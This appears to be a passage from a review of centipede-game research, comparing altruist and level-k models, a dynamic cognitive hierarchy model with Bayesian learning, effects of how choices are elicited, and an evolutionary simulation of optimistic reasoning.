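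The researchers also modeled a more flexible kind of altruist, who puts some weight on the opponent's money. These altruists made up 8% of participants, and their estimated weight was 0.22, so they valued a dollar for the opponent at 22 cents of their own money. That is too little to justify continuing at the last node of McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where giving the opponent a dollar costs 29 cents, but enough in Healy's low-risk game, where it costs 17 cents. The same person could therefore look selfish in one experiment and altruistic in the other.

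Even so, 8% is far below the 30% of Healy's low-risk participants whose reported utilities made it best to continue at every node. Part of the gap may come from how the mixture model defines altruists. It assumes that flexible altruists expect their opponents to be just as altruistic and to know this about each other. It also assumes that all level-k players are selfish. Someone who cares a little about the opponent and reasons only one step ahead fits neither description, and the model would probably classify that person as a selfish level-1 player.

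The two studies are therefore compatible, but Healy's is better evidence of people's preferences because he did not have to infer them from moves that also depend on beliefs.

Iriberri and colleagues also tested McKelvey and Palfrey's idea that selfish players continue because they expect some altruists. About 11% of people fitted this description, but only if they believed that 68% of others were altruists, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey had needed a belief of only 5%. The 68% figure is so far from the share of altruists that the same model found in the population that it looks more like general optimism about the opponent than a reasonable guess about altruism.

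### Learning about the opponent during the game

In ordinary level-k reasoning, a level-2 player is certain that the opponent is at level 1, even after the opponent does something that no level-1 player would do. Lin and Palfrey (2024) avoid this problem in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* with the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model. Level-0 players choose at random at each node. Each higher-level player thinks that the opponent could be at any lower level, knows the relative proportions of players at those levels, and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every move.

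Take a risk-neutral level-2 player who moves first in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game. Suppose there are 1.25 level-1 players for every level-0 player.

1. At the start, the first mover thinks there is a 44% chance that the opponent is at level 0 and a 56% chance that the opponent is at level 1.
2. At nodes 2 and 4, a level-0 opponent continues half the time. A level-1 opponent always continues, because they expect a random player to continue often enough to make it worthwhile.
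3. After the opponent continues at node 2, the chance of level 0 falls to 29%. After a second continuation at node 4, it falls to 17%.
4. At node 6, a level-1 opponent will stop, and a level-0 opponent will continue half the time. The first mover at node 5 therefore sees only an 8% chance that the opponent will continue, and stops.

If the first mover learned nothing from the opponent's earlier moves, they would still see a 22% chance at node 5 that the opponent will continue at the end. This is above the risk-neutral threshold of 14%, so the first mover would continue. The opponent's cooperation makes the first mover less willing to continue, because it suggests that the opponent is thinking and will take the money at the end. In McKelvey and Palfrey's altruist model, the same moves would instead make the first mover more confident that the opponent will continue.

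This difference would not show in the choices of a more risk-averse player. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 33%, and the first mover would stop at node 5 with or without learning. A researcher therefore needs to know something about the player's risk attitude to detect learning during the game from choices.

### Choosing a plan in advance

The dynamic model also implies that the way an experimenter collects choices can change behaviour. In a six-node game, a player who randomly chooses to stop or continue at each turn stops at the first opportunity half the time. Many experiments instead ask participants to choose one of four plans: stop at the first, second or third opportunity, or never stop. Someone who picks a plan at random stops at the first opportunity only a quarter of the time. More sophisticated players who expect some opponents to choose at random therefore have more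 reason to continue when everyone chooses a plan.

If the experimenter asks for a complete plan, with a separate choice at every node, this difference disappears. Half of the eight possible plans then stop at the first opportunity.

Hu and colleagues tested these predictions by having every participant play the same six games in all three ways. The games ended on average at node 3.86 when participants moved in turn or gave a complete plan, and at node 4.00 when they chose one of four plans. The four-plan method differed significantly from the other two, in the direction the theory predicts. Complete plans differed significantly from moving in turn in only one of the six games.

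The effect is small, about a seventh of a node, and is unlikely to explain the large differences between games that Iriberri and colleagues found using the four-plan method. The experiment is also less conclusive about moving in turn, because participants always did that last. They had received no feedback before then, but they had already thought about each game twice. The comparison between the two kinds of plan does not have this problem, since half the sessions used each order.

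The effect sizes did not match the theory. The researchers had chosen three games in which the dynamic model predicted a large effect and three in which it predicted a small one, but the effect was no larger in the first group. A version that combined the dynamic model with quantal response errors accounted better for these differences and fitted the data better overall than either one alone.

Adding errors to the model also raised the estimated average level of reasoning from 1.25 to about 4 for the same set of choices. The estimate rose because the model could now attribute some unexpected moves to mistakes, rather than all of them to shallow reasoning. Like Georgalos's estimate of risk aversion, it depends heavily on how the model treats errors.

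### A possible origin for optimistic beliefs

People may often continue because they are too hopeful about the opponent. In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied why experience or evolution would not have removed this bias, using a simulated population in which people tend to imitate strategies that earn more.

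Some players always stopped immediately. Others aimed for the node with their own highest payoff, without reasoning about the opponent. The rest used level-k reasoning with random errors. For some of these players the errors had no particular direction, for some they led to earlier stopping, and for some, whom the researchers call positively biased, they led to later stopping.

When higher earnings strongly influenced whom people imitated, the positively biased players became the largest group, and those who always stopped at their first opportunity disappeared. The payoffs doubled at every node, so two players who ended the game at node 5 earned 16 times as much as two who ended it at node 1. A player who continued because of excessive hope lost little if the opponent stopped early and could gain a great deal if the opponent was hopeful too. Longer games, which offered larger prizes, favoured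 positive bias over a wider range of error rates.

Depth of reasoning stayed limited even though the model did not penalize thinking. Errors could accumulate with each extra step, so deeper reasoning did not reliably earn more. At the error rate that best fit Kawagoe and Takizawa's data, one stable population was about 60% positively biased level-1 players and 40% players who did not reason about the opponent.

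The simulation shows that optimistic reasoning could survive in games with rapidly growing payoffs, but not that real players are optimistic. The simulated bias is a tendency to settle on a later stopping point, which a liking for risk would also produce. If a liking for risk led to equally high earnings, imitation would spread it just as well.
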